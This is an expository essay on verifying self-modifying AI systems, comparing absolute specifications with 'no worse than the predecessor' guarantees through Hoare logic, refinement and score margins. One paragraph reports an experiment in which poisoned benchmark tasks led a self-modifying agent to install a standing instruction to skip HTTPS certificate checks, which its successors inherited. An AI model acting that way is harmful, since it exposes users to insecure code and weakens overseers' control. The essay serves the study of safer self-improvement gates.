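# "No worse than the predecessor" guarantees and absolute specifications for self-modifying AI

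## Contracts for a program that rewrites itself

A self-modifying AI system is a program that can change its own code and continue running in the changed form. If the system is built around a large language model, it may change the model's learned parameters, a prompt, a stored memory, a tool or the ordinary code around the model. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) divide the process into four stages: the system diagnoses a limitation in itself, generates a candidate revision, evaluates it, and installs it if the evaluation is favourable.

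The predecessor is the program running now, the successor is the program that would replace it, and a rewrite is one such replacement. The gate is the procedure that evaluates a proposed rewrite and accepts or rejects it. A gate can test the successor against a fixed standard, or it can compare the successor with the predecessor and accept it if it is no worse. The choice may hardly matter for a single rewrite, but it matters a great deal over many. The terms needed to explain why come from program verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove that a program does what someone intended.

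### Hoare triples

In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation that people now write as

$$\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\}$$

Here $C$ is a program, the precondition $P$ is a condition on the state of affairs before $C$ runs, and the postcondition $Q$ is a condition on the state afterwards. The triple is true if, whenever $P$ holds at the start and $C$ finishes, $Q$ holds at the end. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models write postconditions, uses a program that finds the largest number in a list $a$:

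$$\{\,|a|>0\,\}\quad m := \mathit{findMax}(a)\quad \{\,m\in a\;\wedge\;\forall x\in a:\; m\ge x\,\}$$

If the list $a$ is not empty, the result $m$ is a member of the list and no member is larger. The postcondition needs both parts, because without $m\in a$ a program that always returned a huge number would pass. Bertrand Meyer, who brought the idea into software development in the early 1990s, called a precondition and postcondition together a program contract.

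A triple requires $Q$ to hold only if $C$ finishes, so a program that loops for ever satisfies every triple. Hoare pointed this out himself, and noted that his rules give no basis for proving that a program terminates. A contract therefore has to state whether it rules out wrong answers, failure to terminate, or both.

A postcondition can also refer to the initial state, and sometimes it must. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) discusses the triple $\{\mathbf{true}\}\,S\,\{z=x+y\}$, which looks like a specification of addition but is satisfied by a program that sets $x$, $y$ and $z$ all to zero. The remedy is to record the initial values under names that the program cannot change, say $x_0$ and $y_0$, and to state the postcondition in terms of those. The paper also gives a smaller example, in a notation due to Carroll Morgan, with precondition $x = X$ and postcondition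 $x > X$. This requires the program to increase $x$ by any amount, such as 1 or 42, so the specification can be written without knowing what value $x$ ought to have.

### The two contracts

The variable can also hold a program. A rewrite is then a step that replaces program $p$ with program $q$, and it can have a postcondition like any other step.

An absolute specification is a one-place condition $S(q)$. It concerns the successor alone. If $P$ and $Q$ are the precondition and postcondition for the job the program does, a natural choice is

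$$S(q)\;:\Longleftrightarrow\;\text{for every input } x \text{ with } P(x),\; q \text{ returns an answer } q(x) \text{ and } Q(x,q(x)) \text{ holds.}$$

A relational postcondition is a condition $R(p,q)$ that relates the successor $q$ to the predecessor $p$. Examples are "wherever $p$ returns an answer, $q$ returns the same answer" and "$q$ gets at least as many test requests right as $p$." When $R$ requires $q$ to be no worse than $p$ in some stated sense, it gives a relative guarantee. There are several such senses, including refinement and relative correctness, and they are not equivalent.

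The gate is a separate thing from either contract. It is a procedure $G$ that takes $p$ and $q$ and returns 1 or 0, and the sequence of versions follows from it:

$$p_{t+1}=\begin{cases} q & \text{if } G(p_t,q)=1\\ p_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A gate enforces a contract only if acceptance, $G(p,q)=1$, guarantees that the contract, either $S(q)$ or $R(p,q)$, holds. A gate that runs a few hundred tests does not fully enforce a contract about all inputs.

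Almost the same formula appears in a working system. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that edits its own harness (the code that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and manages its memory) during a task. A guardian outside the part the agent can edit decides whether an edited harness takes effect. By default, the guardian checks only that the new harness builds, which is a very weak absolute specification. Exo also has a two-place condition, but it governs the agent's records and not its behaviour. The log of messages, tool calls and replacements before any step must be a prefix of the log after it, so no rewrite can erase earlier entries.

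Neither condition concerns whether the successor performs well, and Krentsel and colleagues say explicitly that the protection does not by itself guarantee improved behaviour. In their experiments on held-out tasks from the AppWorld benchmark, the agent that had edited itself matched the 96.9% pass rate of the same starting agent without self-editing, at 61% lower cost. But the researchers made that comparison afterwards, from outside the system, and Exo's default gate would have accepted a successor that performed worse, as long as it built.

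The absolute and relational contracts also differ in what they guarantee over repeated rewrites. By Hoare's rule for loops, if one pass through a loop preserves a condition, any number of passes preserves it. Self-modification is such a loop, so if the original program satisfies $S$ and the gate accepts only successors that satisfy $S$, every version satisfies $S$. One can also check the latest version against $S$ without seeing any of the others. A relational postcondition instead gives a chain of relations between consecutive versions, $R(p_0,p_1)$, $R(p_1,p_2)$, and so on, and $R$ must be transitive for the chain to imply $R(p_0,p_n)$, which relates the first version to the last.

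Whether "no worse than" is transitive depends on how the contract defines it. Naumann (2020), in *Thirty-seven years of relational Hoare logic*, points out that the obvious rule for chaining two comparisons is unsound when the middle program might fail to terminate. Suppose the contract requires only that successive versions agree whenever both return an answer. If the first version answers a request correctly, the second hangs on it, and the third answers it wrongly, then each neighbouring pair satisfies the contract because the second version never returns an answer, yet the first and third disagree. Requiring termination as part of the contract rules out this particular failure.

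### A controller with ten cases

A controller that answers ten kinds of request, numbered 1 to 10, can illustrate how the contracts differ. Its original version is $p_0$.

| Request | What $p_0$ does |
|---|---|
| Cases 1 to 8 | Gives the right answer |
| Case 9 | Gives a wrong answer, which nobody has noticed |
| Case 10 | Gives no answer |

Let $a_i$ be the right answer to case $i$. The full absolute specification is then $q(i)=a_i$ for all ten values of $i$, and $p_0$ fails it. More seriously, nobody can apply this specification, because the people in charge of the controller do not have the list $a_1,\dots,a_{10}$. They have $p_0$, which has served them well, and they believe its wrong answer on case 9 is correct. If they wrote the specification themselves, they would quite likely include that mistake.

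A relational postcondition compares a successor $q$ with its predecessor $p$, so it doesn't require a list of the correct answers $a_i$. Let $R(p,q)$ be the condition that $q(i)=p(i)$ for every case $i$ that $p$ answers. If $p$ answers only the first nine cases, a successor that gives the same nine answers faster and also answers case 10 satisfies $R$, but one that no longer gives $p$'s answer on case 4 does not.

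Comparing a new version with its predecessor is especially attractive for an AI system whose good behaviour nobody can fully write down. Hoare offered his proofs of correctness on the condition that the user's intentions "can be described rigorously", as they can for division or sorting. No one has such a description for an assistant that is supposed to be helpful and honest and to do no harm in situations its makers never thought of. Even rough substitutes are scarce. Krentsel and colleagues cite a study of agents in production in which 75% of the teams interviewed evaluated their agents without a benchmark set.

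Hoare's approach to modifying large programs was an absolute contract. He wrote that one may always replace a subroutine with another that meets the same criterion of correctness. This rule is no use to someone who has no criterion. The predecessor, however, is always available, and anyone with access can run it on any input. With a relative guarantee, people trust the predecessor instead of a written specification, and whether that is better depends on how good the predecessor was.

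### Reasoning about two programs at once

For its first decades, program verification mostly dealt with one program at a time. Apt and Olderog begin their account with a 1949 talk in which Alan Turing proposed that programmers attach assertions to a routine so that someone could check them one by one. Robert Floyd turned this into a formal method for flowcharts in 1967, and two years later Hoare adapted it to ordinary program text.

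Nick Benton gave relational Hoare logic its name in 2004. His concern was compilers, which rewrite programs to make them faster and had better not change what they compute. His judgments have the form $S_1 \sim S_2 : \Psi \Rightarrow \Phi$, meaning that if the relation $\Psi$ holds between the variables of the two programs beforehand, then $\Phi$ holds between them after each has run. Apt and Olderog illustrate this with a loop that recomputes the same value on every pass:

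$$S_1:\ \textbf{while } i<n \textbf{ do } x:=y+1;\ i:=i+x \textbf{ od}$$
$$S_2:\ x:=y+1;\ \textbf{while } i<n \textbf{ do } i:=i+x \textbf{ od}$$

If the two programs start with equal values of $i$, $n$ and $y$, they also end with equal values of all three. One can prove this without knowing what the loop is for. The relation has to leave out $x$ because, if $i \geq n$ at the start, $S_2$ changes $x$ and $S_1$ does not. The comparison therefore guarantees nothing about $x$ or any other variable it leaves out.

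Naumann dates the start of the subject to 1983, two decades before Benton's paper. That year Nissim Francez published "Product Properties and Their Direct Verification", which already contained many of the rules, but hardly anyone cited it. Francez saw that one can rename the variables of one program so that it cannot interfere with another, then run the two in sequence. A claim about the pair then becomes an ordinary Hoare triple about the combined program. Gilles Barthe and co-workers rediscovered this method in 2004 for proving that programs do not leak secrets. Naumann traces the underlying idea to work in the 1970s on showing that a program with concrete data structures matches a more abstract algorithm.

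Because of this trick, relational logic can in principle prove nothing about simple programs that ordinary Hoare logic could not prove about the combined program. It can make proofs easier, but it is not clear in general when it does. Francez ended his paper by asking for a formal characterisation of the situations in which direct comparison is simpler, and Naumann listed the question as still open in 2020. The question matters for relative guarantees for AI because the hope behind them is that comparing two versions is easier than specifying either. It plainly is for many pairs of similar programs, but there is no theorem that it always will be. The programs in this literature are also mostly short and have an exact mathematical meaning, unlike an agent built around a language model.

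### Whether an agent can trust its successor

The same problem arises in agent foundations, a field that studies idealised reasoning agents mathematically. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe an agent called Emmy who, unlike the agents in most textbook models, is part of the environment she acts on. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, so she can alter herself. They ask how she can be sure that she makes only changes that help, and that she will not modify her original goals in ways she would not want.

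"Embedded Agency" calls the general problem robust delegation: an initial agent wants to build a more intelligent successor to pursue its goals. The initial agent decides exactly which successor to make, but the successor is much more intelligent, so each holds all the power in a sense. This is harder than the compiler case, where a person or a theorem prover stands outside both programs and compares them. Here the predecessor itself must decide whether to approve a successor it cannot out-think. The Gödel machine and the work on tiling agents try to have the predecessor do this by proof, which has its own difficulties. The initial agent presumably cannot write out what a smarter agent should do in every situation, but it could conceivably establish that the successor will do no worse than it would itself.

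Even if she could, two worries would remain, and both appear in the controller. One is that successors inherit flaws. Since $p_0$ is wrong on case 9, the condition $R$ requires every successor to make the same error, and the gate rejects any candidate that corrects it. Pu and colleagues report a similar result from an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a real self-modifying agent. Poisoned benchmark tasks led the agent to write itself a standing instruction to bypass HTTPS certificate verification, which checks that a program is connected to the intended server. Later versions inherited the instruction and produced insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds of evolution on a clean benchmark.

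Small losses can also add up. A gate that relies on noisy measurements has to allow some slack, called the margin. Suppose requests are spread evenly across the ten cases, so that $p_0$ answers 80% of them correctly, and the gate accepts any successor whose share of correct answers is at most half a percentage point below its predecessor's. Twenty rewrites, each within the margin, can lower the share to 70%, which is the same drop as losing one of the eight good cases entirely.

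## What "no worse than the predecessor" can mean

For the ten-case controller, the condition $R$ required a successor to repeat every answer its predecessor gave. A team comparing two models' benchmark scores means something else by "no worse", and the two tests can disagree about the same pair of programs. Five relations cover most of what people mean by the phrase. They accept different successors and require different knowledge to apply.

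All five are easier to state if we treat a program as a set of pairs. A deterministic program $p$ consists of the pairs $(x,y)$ such that $p$, run on input $x$, stops and returns $y$. Its domain, $\mathrm{dom}(p)$, is the set of inputs on which it returns something. The controller $p_0$ has nine pairs, because it never returns an answer for case 10. We can write a specification the same way, as the set $A$ of pairs $(x,y)$ in which $y$ is an acceptable answer to $x$. An input may have several acceptable answers, but for the controller $A$ contains only the ten pairs $(i,a_i)$.

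### Equivalence and refinement

Two programs are behaviourally equivalent if they answer the same inputs in the same way:

$$\mathrm{dom}(q)=\mathrm{dom}(p)\quad\text{and}\quad q(x)=p(x)\ \text{ for every } x\in\mathrm{dom}(p).$$

As with an optimising compiler, speed and memory use may change, since the pairs do not record them.

Refinement also lets the successor answer inputs that the predecessor left unanswered:

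$$q\supseteq p,\quad\text{that is,}\quad q(x)=p(x)\ \text{ for every } x\in\mathrm{dom}(p).$$

For the controller, this is condition $R$ again. A successor that hangs on a request its predecessor answered does not refine that predecessor. Refinement therefore avoids the failure Naumann described, in which a version that never answers breaks the chain of comparisons.

The definition also applies to specifications, which may accept several answers. $A'$ refines $A$ if $A'$ covers every input that $A$ covers and, on those inputs, accepts only answers that $A$ accepts. *Toward a theory of program repair* (Khaireddine, Zakharchenko and colleagues, 2023) defines a correct program as one that refines its specification. An absolute contract and a refinement guarantee therefore use the same relation, but the first requires the new program to refine a specification and the second requires it to refine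 its predecessor.

Refinement preserves a program's harmless incidental behaviour as well as its mistakes. *Program Derivation by Correctness Enhancements* (Diallo, Ghardallou and colleagues, 2016) considers a specification that requires only that the final value of $x$ equal the sum of the initial $x$ and $y$. A loop meets this specification by adding 1 to $x$ and subtracting 1 from $y$ until $y$ reaches zero. The two assignments $x:=x+y;\ y:=0$ refine the loop. The single assignment $x:=x+y$ does not, because it leaves $y$ unchanged, although the specification never mentions the final value of $y$. Someone who has only the loop can't tell which parts of its behaviour were required and which came from the design. For the same reason, a new assistant that gives its predecessor's correct answer in different words does not refine that predecessor. But if other code had come to rely on $y$ being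 zero, requiring refinement would have protected that code.

### Relative correctness

Ali Mili and his co-authors needed a more permissive relation for program repair. Khaireddine and colleagues estimate that code usually contains about a dozen faults per thousand lines, so removing one fault seldom makes a program correct. A repair should therefore count as a success if it leaves the program more correct than before.

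Their definition uses the competence domain, the set of inputs on which a program satisfies a given specification:

$$CD_A(p)=\mathrm{dom}(A\cap p)=\{x\in\mathrm{dom}(p):(x,p(x))\in A\}.$$

For the controller, $CD_A(p_0)=\{1,\dots,8\}$. A program is absolutely correct exactly when its competence domain is all of $\mathrm{dom}(A)$. Relative correctness is then inclusion between competence domains:

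$$CD_A(q)\supseteq CD_A(p).$$

The successor $q$ must be right on every input where the predecessor was right, and may do anything elsewhere. In the literature, such a $q$ is "more-correct" even if it is right on exactly the same inputs as the predecessor, and "strictly more-correct" if it is also right on others.

The successor need not give the *same* right answers as its predecessor. Benabdelali, Labed Jilani and colleagues (2018), in *Programming Without Refinement*, rank ten small programs against a specification that takes a natural number $s$ and accepts any result between $s^2$ and $s^3$. A program that returns $2s^3-8$ is right only at $s=2$, where it returns 8. A program that squares its input is right everywhere, so it is strictly more correct, although it returns 4 at $s=2$. Khaireddine and colleagues use this distinction to criticize ordinary regression testing, which checks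 that a new version preserves the old one's correct behaviour. Passing such a test in full is sufficient for relative correctness but not necessary, because a successor can fail it by giving different right answers. The distinction matters a good deal for a system that writes prose or code, but not for the controller, which has only one right answer per case.

A small experiment shows that, under this relation, a sequence of acceptable rewrites can pass through programs that are all still wrong. In *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement*, Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili (2016) took a correct program that writes a number as the difference of two squares and damaged it in three places. They then ran a tool that generates variants by changing one arithmetic operator at a time. None of the first 48 variants was correct on the test inputs, so a gate that required absolute correctness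 would have rejected them all and stopped. Two were strictly more correct than the damaged program. None of the 48 variants generated from one of these improved on it, but the other led back to the original program after two more repairs. The example is tiny, and the programs were judged only on the inputs tried.

### The refinement theorem

Relative correctness depends on the specification $A$, whereas refinement makes no mention of one. Khaireddine and colleagues prove a theorem that connects them, for deterministic programs:

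$$q\supseteq p\iff CD_A(q)\supseteq CD_A(p)\ \text{ for every specification } A.$$

For the left-to-right direction, if $q$ contains every pair in $p$, then $A\cap q$ contains every pair in $A\cap p$, so the domain of $A\cap q$ includes that of $A\cap p$. For the other direction, we take $p$ itself as the specification. The predecessor meets this specification on every input it answers, so $CD_p(p)=\mathrm{dom}(p)$. By assumption, $q$ also meets it on all those inputs, and the only answer that does so on input $x$ is $p(x)$. Hence $q(x)=p(x)$ throughout $\mathrm{dom}(p)$, so $q$ refines $p$.

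So anyone who wants a successor that is at least as correct whatever the specification turns out to be must require refinement. But that includes perverse specifications, such as the one containing only the pair $(9,p_0(9))$, which makes the controller's mistake on case 9 the right answer. A successor that repairs case 9 is less correct by that specification, so it can't be a refinement. Diallo, Ghardallou and colleagues conclude that programmers should ask why a rewrite should satisfy all specifications when only one matters. That question is harder to dismiss for someone who doesn't have that one specification.

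### Scores and margins

Most work on self-improving agents uses neither relation and compares average performance. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a request is $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ be the reward, between 0 and 1, for answering $x$ with $y$ (and 0 if the program gives no answer). The expected score of $p$ is

$$J(p)=\sum_{x}\theta(x)\,r(x,p(x)),$$

and the successor is no worse if $J(q)\ge J(p)$. When the reward is simply 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 otherwise, $J(p)$ is the probability that a request falls in the competence domain. Khaireddine and colleagues call this the program's reliability.

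Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, use the strict form. They study agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model, and call an adoption reliable only if it raises the expected reward over users' tasks. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, propose a gate that requires improvement on validation data and caps the successor's capacity, roughly the variety of functions it could learn. The cap is a condition on the successor alone, so their gate combines a score comparison with an absolute specification.

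Averages suit these systems partly because a language-model agent can answer the same request differently on each run. *Program Derivation by Correctness Enhancements* defines relative correctness for programs with several possible outcomes. The successor's competence domain, the set of inputs for which at least one possible answer is acceptable, must contain the predecessor's. Within the predecessor's domain, the successor may give a wrong answer only if the predecessor could have given it too. But this definition ignores how probable each answer is. A language model that samples its output can produce almost any text with some minute probability, so nearly any two such models would satisfy it. An expected score at least distinguishes a model that is right 99% of the time from one that is right 1% of the time.

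If the gate allows a margin $\varepsilon$, equality within the margin is the condition $|J(q)-J(p)|\le\varepsilon$. A gate has no reason to reject a large improvement, so it normally uses only the lower half:

$$J(q)\ge J(p)-\varepsilon .$$

Cai and colleagues use a two-sided margin for part of their test. They divide tasks into those the current agent fails and those it already handles, which they call retained tasks. If $Z$ is the current failure rate, $L$ is what the changes on failed tasks add to the overall score, and the average absolute change in expected reward on retained tasks is at most $\delta$, then

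$$J(q)-J(p)\ \ge\ L-(1-Z)\,\delta .$$

A rewrite therefore improves the agent if its gains on failures exceed the largest loss that the margin allows elsewhere.

### Five successors of the controller

Suppose again that requests are spread evenly over the ten cases and that the score is the share of right answers, so $p_0$ scores 0.8. The margin is one case, or $\varepsilon=0.1$. Each successor below is a candidate to replace $p_0$ directly.

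| Successor | Score | Equivalent | Refinement | Relatively correct | Score no lower | Within the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q_1$: copies $p_0$ | 0.8 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| $q_2$: adds the right answer on case 10, changes nothing else | 0.9 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| $q_3$: repairs case 9, changes nothing else | 0.9 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| $q_4$: right on cases 2 to 10, wrong on case 1 | 0.9 | no | no | no | yes | yes |
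| $q_5$: wrong on case 8, otherwise copies $p_0$ | 0.7 | no | no | no | no | yes |

The pattern holds beyond this example. For a fixed specification and a score that counts right answers, each relation in the table implies those to its right. Equivalence implies refinement, refinement implies relative correctness, and so on.

$q_2$, $q_3$ and $q_4$ all score 0.9, so a gate that uses only the score treats them the same. Yet $q_4$ fails a case that $p_0$ handled, and how much that matters depends on how common case 1 is. If case 1 made up half of all requests and the other nine cases shared the rest equally, $p_0$ would score about 0.89 and $q_4$ only 0.5. A relatively correct successor can't score worse than its predecessor under any weighting of the inputs, because its competence domain contains the predecessor's. Conversely, a successor that isn't relatively correct scores worse under some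 weighting. With all the weight on case 1, for example, $q_4$ scores 0 and $p_0$ scores 1. Relative correctness therefore protects against a lower score when the distribution of requests is unknown, much as refinement offers protection when the specification is unknown.

Cai and colleagues' condition also admits $q_4$ if the margin $\delta$ on retained tasks is wide enough. The controller fails two cases in ten, so $Z=0.2$. Getting cases 9 and 10 right contributes $L=0.2$, and losing one of the eight retained cases lowers the average score on them by $1/8$. With $\delta=1/8$, the guaranteed gain is $0.2-0.8\times\tfrac18=0.1$, which equals the rise from 0.8 to 0.9. Setting $\delta=0$ would exclude $q_4$, and for a deterministic program with right-or-wrong scoring, the condition would amount to strict relative correctness.

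Real model updates look much more like $q_4$ than like $q_2$ or $q_3$. Researchers call an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measure the rate as

$$\mathrm{NFR}=\Pr[\,q\text{ wrong}\mid p\text{ right}\,],$$

so a successor is relatively correct on a test set exactly when its rate there is zero. By this formula $q_4$ has a rate of one in eight. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) divides by all test items instead, which would make it one in ten, so published rates are not always comparable.

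Sheng and Lu examined six updates of open-weight models, nearly all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose in every update, by between 4 percentage points (Qwen2.5 to Qwen3) and 29 (Llama 2 to Llama 3). But the new models also failed some questions that the old ones had answered correctly. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 gave the reference answer, "blue whale", and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. In each of the five updates between models of comparable strength, the new model failed 10 to 17 of the HumanEval programming problems that the old one had solved. The old models had solved at most 125 of the problems counted, so each of these new models failed at least 8% of the problems its predecessor had solved.

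These figures come from a single answer per model to each question, so some flips may be on questions that both models answer inconsistently. The updates were also new releases trained by companies, and a self-modifying agent that edits one tool might change far fewer answers. However, *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips in updates with small overall gains, and in the worst cases the share exceeded 60%. If this pattern carries over to self-modification, a gate that accepts many small score gains will also accept many losses on individual tasks.

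### Which relations need a specification

We can test equivalence and refinement by running both programs on the same sample of inputs and comparing the outputs, though covering all inputs takes a proof. The comparison doesn't require knowing which answers are right, but both relations rule out the repair of case 9, as the row for $q_3$ shows.

Relative correctness permits the repair, but the gate can no longer do without the specification. Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili write the test for a single input $x$ as

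$$\Omega(x,p(x))\Rightarrow\Omega(x,q(x)),$$

where $\Omega$ is an oracle, a procedure that decides whether an answer meets the specification. If the predecessor's answer passes, the successor's must pass too. The oracle appears on both sides of the arrow. Relative correctness is therefore relative in its verdict and not in its inputs: it ranks one program against another, but it needs the same standard as an absolute test to do so.

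How hard it is to obtain an oracle depends on the task. Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili's was easy to write because checking a difference of two squares only requires squaring two numbers and subtracting. In a larger trial, reported in *A Generic Algorithm for Program Repair*, Khaireddine, Zakharchenko and Mili (2017) made six changes to a 563-line program and judged the candidate repairs on 5,542 test inputs, using the original program as the specification. That is a sensible way to study repair, but someone with a real faulty program doesn't have the correct version to compare against.

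The gate needs a judgment only on inputs where $p$ and $q$ give different answers, because where they agree the implication is true regardless of $\Omega$. To compare $q_3$ with $p_0$, someone has to find the right answer to case 9 but not to the other nine cases. This is far less work than writing out the whole of $A$. But if the people in charge of the controller act as the oracle, they will reject the repair, as refinement does, because they believe $p_0$'s answer on case 9.

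Computing a score, with or without a margin, requires both the reward $r$, which is effectively a standard of correctness, and the distribution $\theta$. In practice, a team supplies both with a benchmark, a sample of tasks with known answers, which takes much less work to produce than a full specification. The same sample can also be used to test a stricter relation. Cai and colleagues mention a system called HarnessX that checks for regressions on tasks it had already solved, which amounts to testing relative correctness on a sample. Another system, Self-Harness, requires its total score to rise on at least one of two task sets and fall on neither, so it could accept a successor like $q_4$.

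### Which relations survive a chain of rewrites

The relation "no worse than" is reflexive if every program is no worse than itself, and transitive if $r$ is no worse than $p$ whenever $r$ is no worse than $q$ and $q$ is no worse than $p$. Reflexivity lets a gate accept an unchanged copy. Transitivity ensures that if each version is no worse than the one before it, the last version is no worse than the first.

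Equivalence, refinement, relative correctness and a score that is no lower are all reflexive and transitive, because equality, set inclusion and $\ge$ are. The strict form of the score, $J(q)>J(p)$, is transitive but not reflexive, so a gate that uses it rejects $q_1$. Refinement is also antisymmetric, meaning that two programs that refine each other must behave identically. Relative correctness is not antisymmetric. For example, squaring and cubing are equally correct under the specification of Benabdelali and colleagues, so a system could switch between them forever, with every rewrite passing the gate. Relative correctness also leaves some pairs unranked, such as $p_0$ and $q_4$, whereas a score ranks any two programs.

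Transitivity holds only while the standard stays fixed. Suppose a gate accepts $q_4$ in place of $p_0$ while requests are spread evenly, and case 1 then grows to half of all requests. The gate would now accept $p_0$ in place of $q_4$, so two changes, each accepted as an improvement, would return the system to $p_0$. Cai and colleagues prove that the guaranteed gains of their accepted rewrites add up, with high probability, when the reward and the task distribution stay fixed. If the distribution drifts, they subtract the accumulated drift from the guarantee.

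A margin destroys transitivity even when nothing drifts. The relation is still reflexive, since no program scores below itself. But $p_0$ is right on eight cases, $q_5$ on seven, and a further successor might be right on six. With a margin of one case, each step is acceptable, and yet the gate would reject the last program if it compared it directly with $p_0$. In general, $J(q)\ge J(p)-\varepsilon$ and $J(r)\ge J(q)-\varepsilon$ give only

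$$J(r)\ge J(p)-2\varepsilon,$$

because the second comparison starts from a score that may already have fallen by $\varepsilon$, and the gate keeps no record of the fall.

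## Proving a relation between two versions without a full specification

The best argument for relative guarantees is that proving them for every input can take little work. When two programs are nearly alike, one can often prove that they produce the same outputs without working out what either computes.

### A proof about two loops

Benton (2004), in *Simple Relational Correctness Proofs for Static Analyses and Program Transformations*, interpreted properties of programs as relations instead of conditions on a single state. As before, $S_1\sim S_2:\Psi\Rightarrow\Phi$ means that the two programs lead from the relation $\Psi$ to the relation $\Phi$. The rule for sequencing splits each program into two parts and compares them part by part:

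$$\frac{A\sim A':\Psi\Rightarrow\Theta\qquad B\sim B':\Theta\Rightarrow\Phi}{A;B\;\sim\;A';B':\Psi\Rightarrow\Phi}$$

If the first parts of the two programs lead from $\Psi$ to $\Theta$, and the second parts lead from $\Theta$ to $\Phi$, then the whole programs lead from $\Psi$ to $\Phi$. Whoever writes the proof chooses where to cut the programs and which relation $\Theta$ to use there. Either part of a program may be empty, so one program can take a step while the other does nothing.

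Loops have a similar rule, which Naumann gives for two loops that run in step:

$$\frac{\Theta\text{ implies }(e\Leftrightarrow e')\qquad A\sim A':\Theta\wedge e\wedge e'\Rightarrow\Theta}{\textbf{while }e\textbf{ do }A\;\sim\;\textbf{while }e'\textbf{ do }A':\Theta\Rightarrow\Theta\wedge\neg e\wedge\neg e'}$$

These rules are enough to prove the compiler rewrite from the first section, which moves a repeated calculation out of a loop. With primes on the successor's variables, the two programs are:

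$$p:\ \textbf{while } i<n \textbf{ do } x:=y+1;\ i:=i+x \textbf{ od}$$
$$q:\ x':=y'+1;\ \textbf{while } i'<n' \textbf{ do } i':=i'+x' \textbf{ od}$$

Let $\Psi$ be the relation $i=i'$, $n=n'$ and $y=y'$. The claim is that if $\Psi$ holds at the start, it holds at the end.

1. The successor runs $x':=y'+1$ while the predecessor waits. This changes nothing in $\Psi$, so afterwards $\Psi$ still holds and $x'=y'+1$ as well. Call this stronger relation $\Theta$.
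2. Since $i=i'$ and $n=n'$, the test $i<n$ succeeds exactly when $i'<n'$ does. The two loops therefore make the same number of passes, and if one runs for ever, so does the other.
3. On each pass, the predecessor replaces $i$ with $i+(y+1)$. The successor replaces $i'$ with $i'+x'$, which equals $i'+(y'+1)$. The old values of $i$ and $i'$ were equal, and so are $y$ and $y'$, so the new values are equal too. No other variable in $\Theta$ changes, so $\Theta$ still holds.
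4. By the loop rule, $\Theta$ holds when the loops finish, and by the sequencing rule, the whole programs lead from $\Psi$ to $\Theta$. Dropping $x'=y'+1$ from $\Theta$ leaves $\Psi$.

Nothing in these steps depends on what the loop is for. An absolute specification would have to state the final value of $i$. If $i$ starts at $i_0\ge n$, it stays there. If $i_0<n$ and $y\ge 0$, it ends at

$$i_0+(y+1)\left\lceil\frac{n-i_0}{y+1}\right\rceil,$$

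and if $i_0<n$ and $y<0$, the loop never ends. The relational proof avoids all of this and would go through unchanged if the formula were much worse.

### Turning two programs into one

Software for checking relational proofs is less common than software for checking ordinary ones, so it helps to merge the two programs into a single product program. For the loops above, one product is

$$x':=y'+1;\ \textbf{while } i<n \textbf{ do } x:=y+1;\ i:=i+x;\ i':=i'+x' \textbf{ od}$$

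together with a check before each test that $i<n$ and $i'<n'$ agree. The relational claim then becomes the ordinary Hoare triple with $\Psi$ as both precondition and postcondition, and $\Theta$ becomes an ordinary loop invariant. Naumann proves that this reduction is exact for claims about runs that finish, provided that the product covers every pair of finishing runs.

The same two programs have many products, and the difficulty of the proof depends on which one is used. Francez's construction, which runs one program to the end and then the other, is also valid here. But between the two loops, the proof has to record exactly what the first one computed, which brings back the formula with the rounded-up fraction. The proof is easier when the two programs are aligned closely enough that simple equalities hold at each matched point. Banerjee, Nagasamudram and colleagues (2019) likewise observe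 in *A Relational Program Logic with Data Abstraction and Dynamic Framing* that a good alignment can often remove the need to find and prove a full functional specification.

### Comparing assertions across versions

Most rewrites are supposed to change behaviour somewhere, so requiring identical behaviour would be too strict. *Differential Assertion Checking* (Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues, 2013) compares two versions only on their assertions, conditions in the code that must hold whenever execution reaches them. The new version has a differential error if, for some input, the old version can finish without failing an assertion and the new one can finish having failed one. If no such input exists, the paper calls the new version relatively correct.

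Their first example copies text from one buffer to another. The old loop reads the next character before checking whether there is room for it, while the corrected loop checks first. To prove by itself that the corrected version never accesses memory it shouldn't, one would need a record of every buffer's size, a precondition relating those sizes to the procedure's arguments, and a loop invariant. To compare the two versions, the researchers instead put an assertion $\mathit{Valid}(e)$ before every access to an address $e$, and leave $\mathit{Valid}$ undefined. Their tool proves that whenever the old version passes all its assertions, so does the new one. Since $\mathit{Valid}$ could mean anything, this shows that the new version accesses no address that the old one doesn't. When the versions are swapped, the tool finds a counterexample with a buffer size of zero, which is the original bug.

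The proof assumes nothing about $\mathit{Valid}$, so it holds whichever addresses are valid. The same method can express equality. With an undefined predicate on the programs' outputs, the check succeeds exactly when the programs are equivalent, ignoring termination. This is close to the refinement theorem, under which a successor that is at least as correct as its predecessor for every possible specification must keep all the predecessor's answers.

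To find the relations it needs, the tool pairs up matching procedures and variables and proposes simple candidates, such as "these two are equal" or "this one is no larger". It discards any candidate it can't prove from the others and repeats until there are none left to discard. This worked automatically on six of seven small pairs of buggy and corrected programs. For the seventh, a person had to add that a loop index never decreases.

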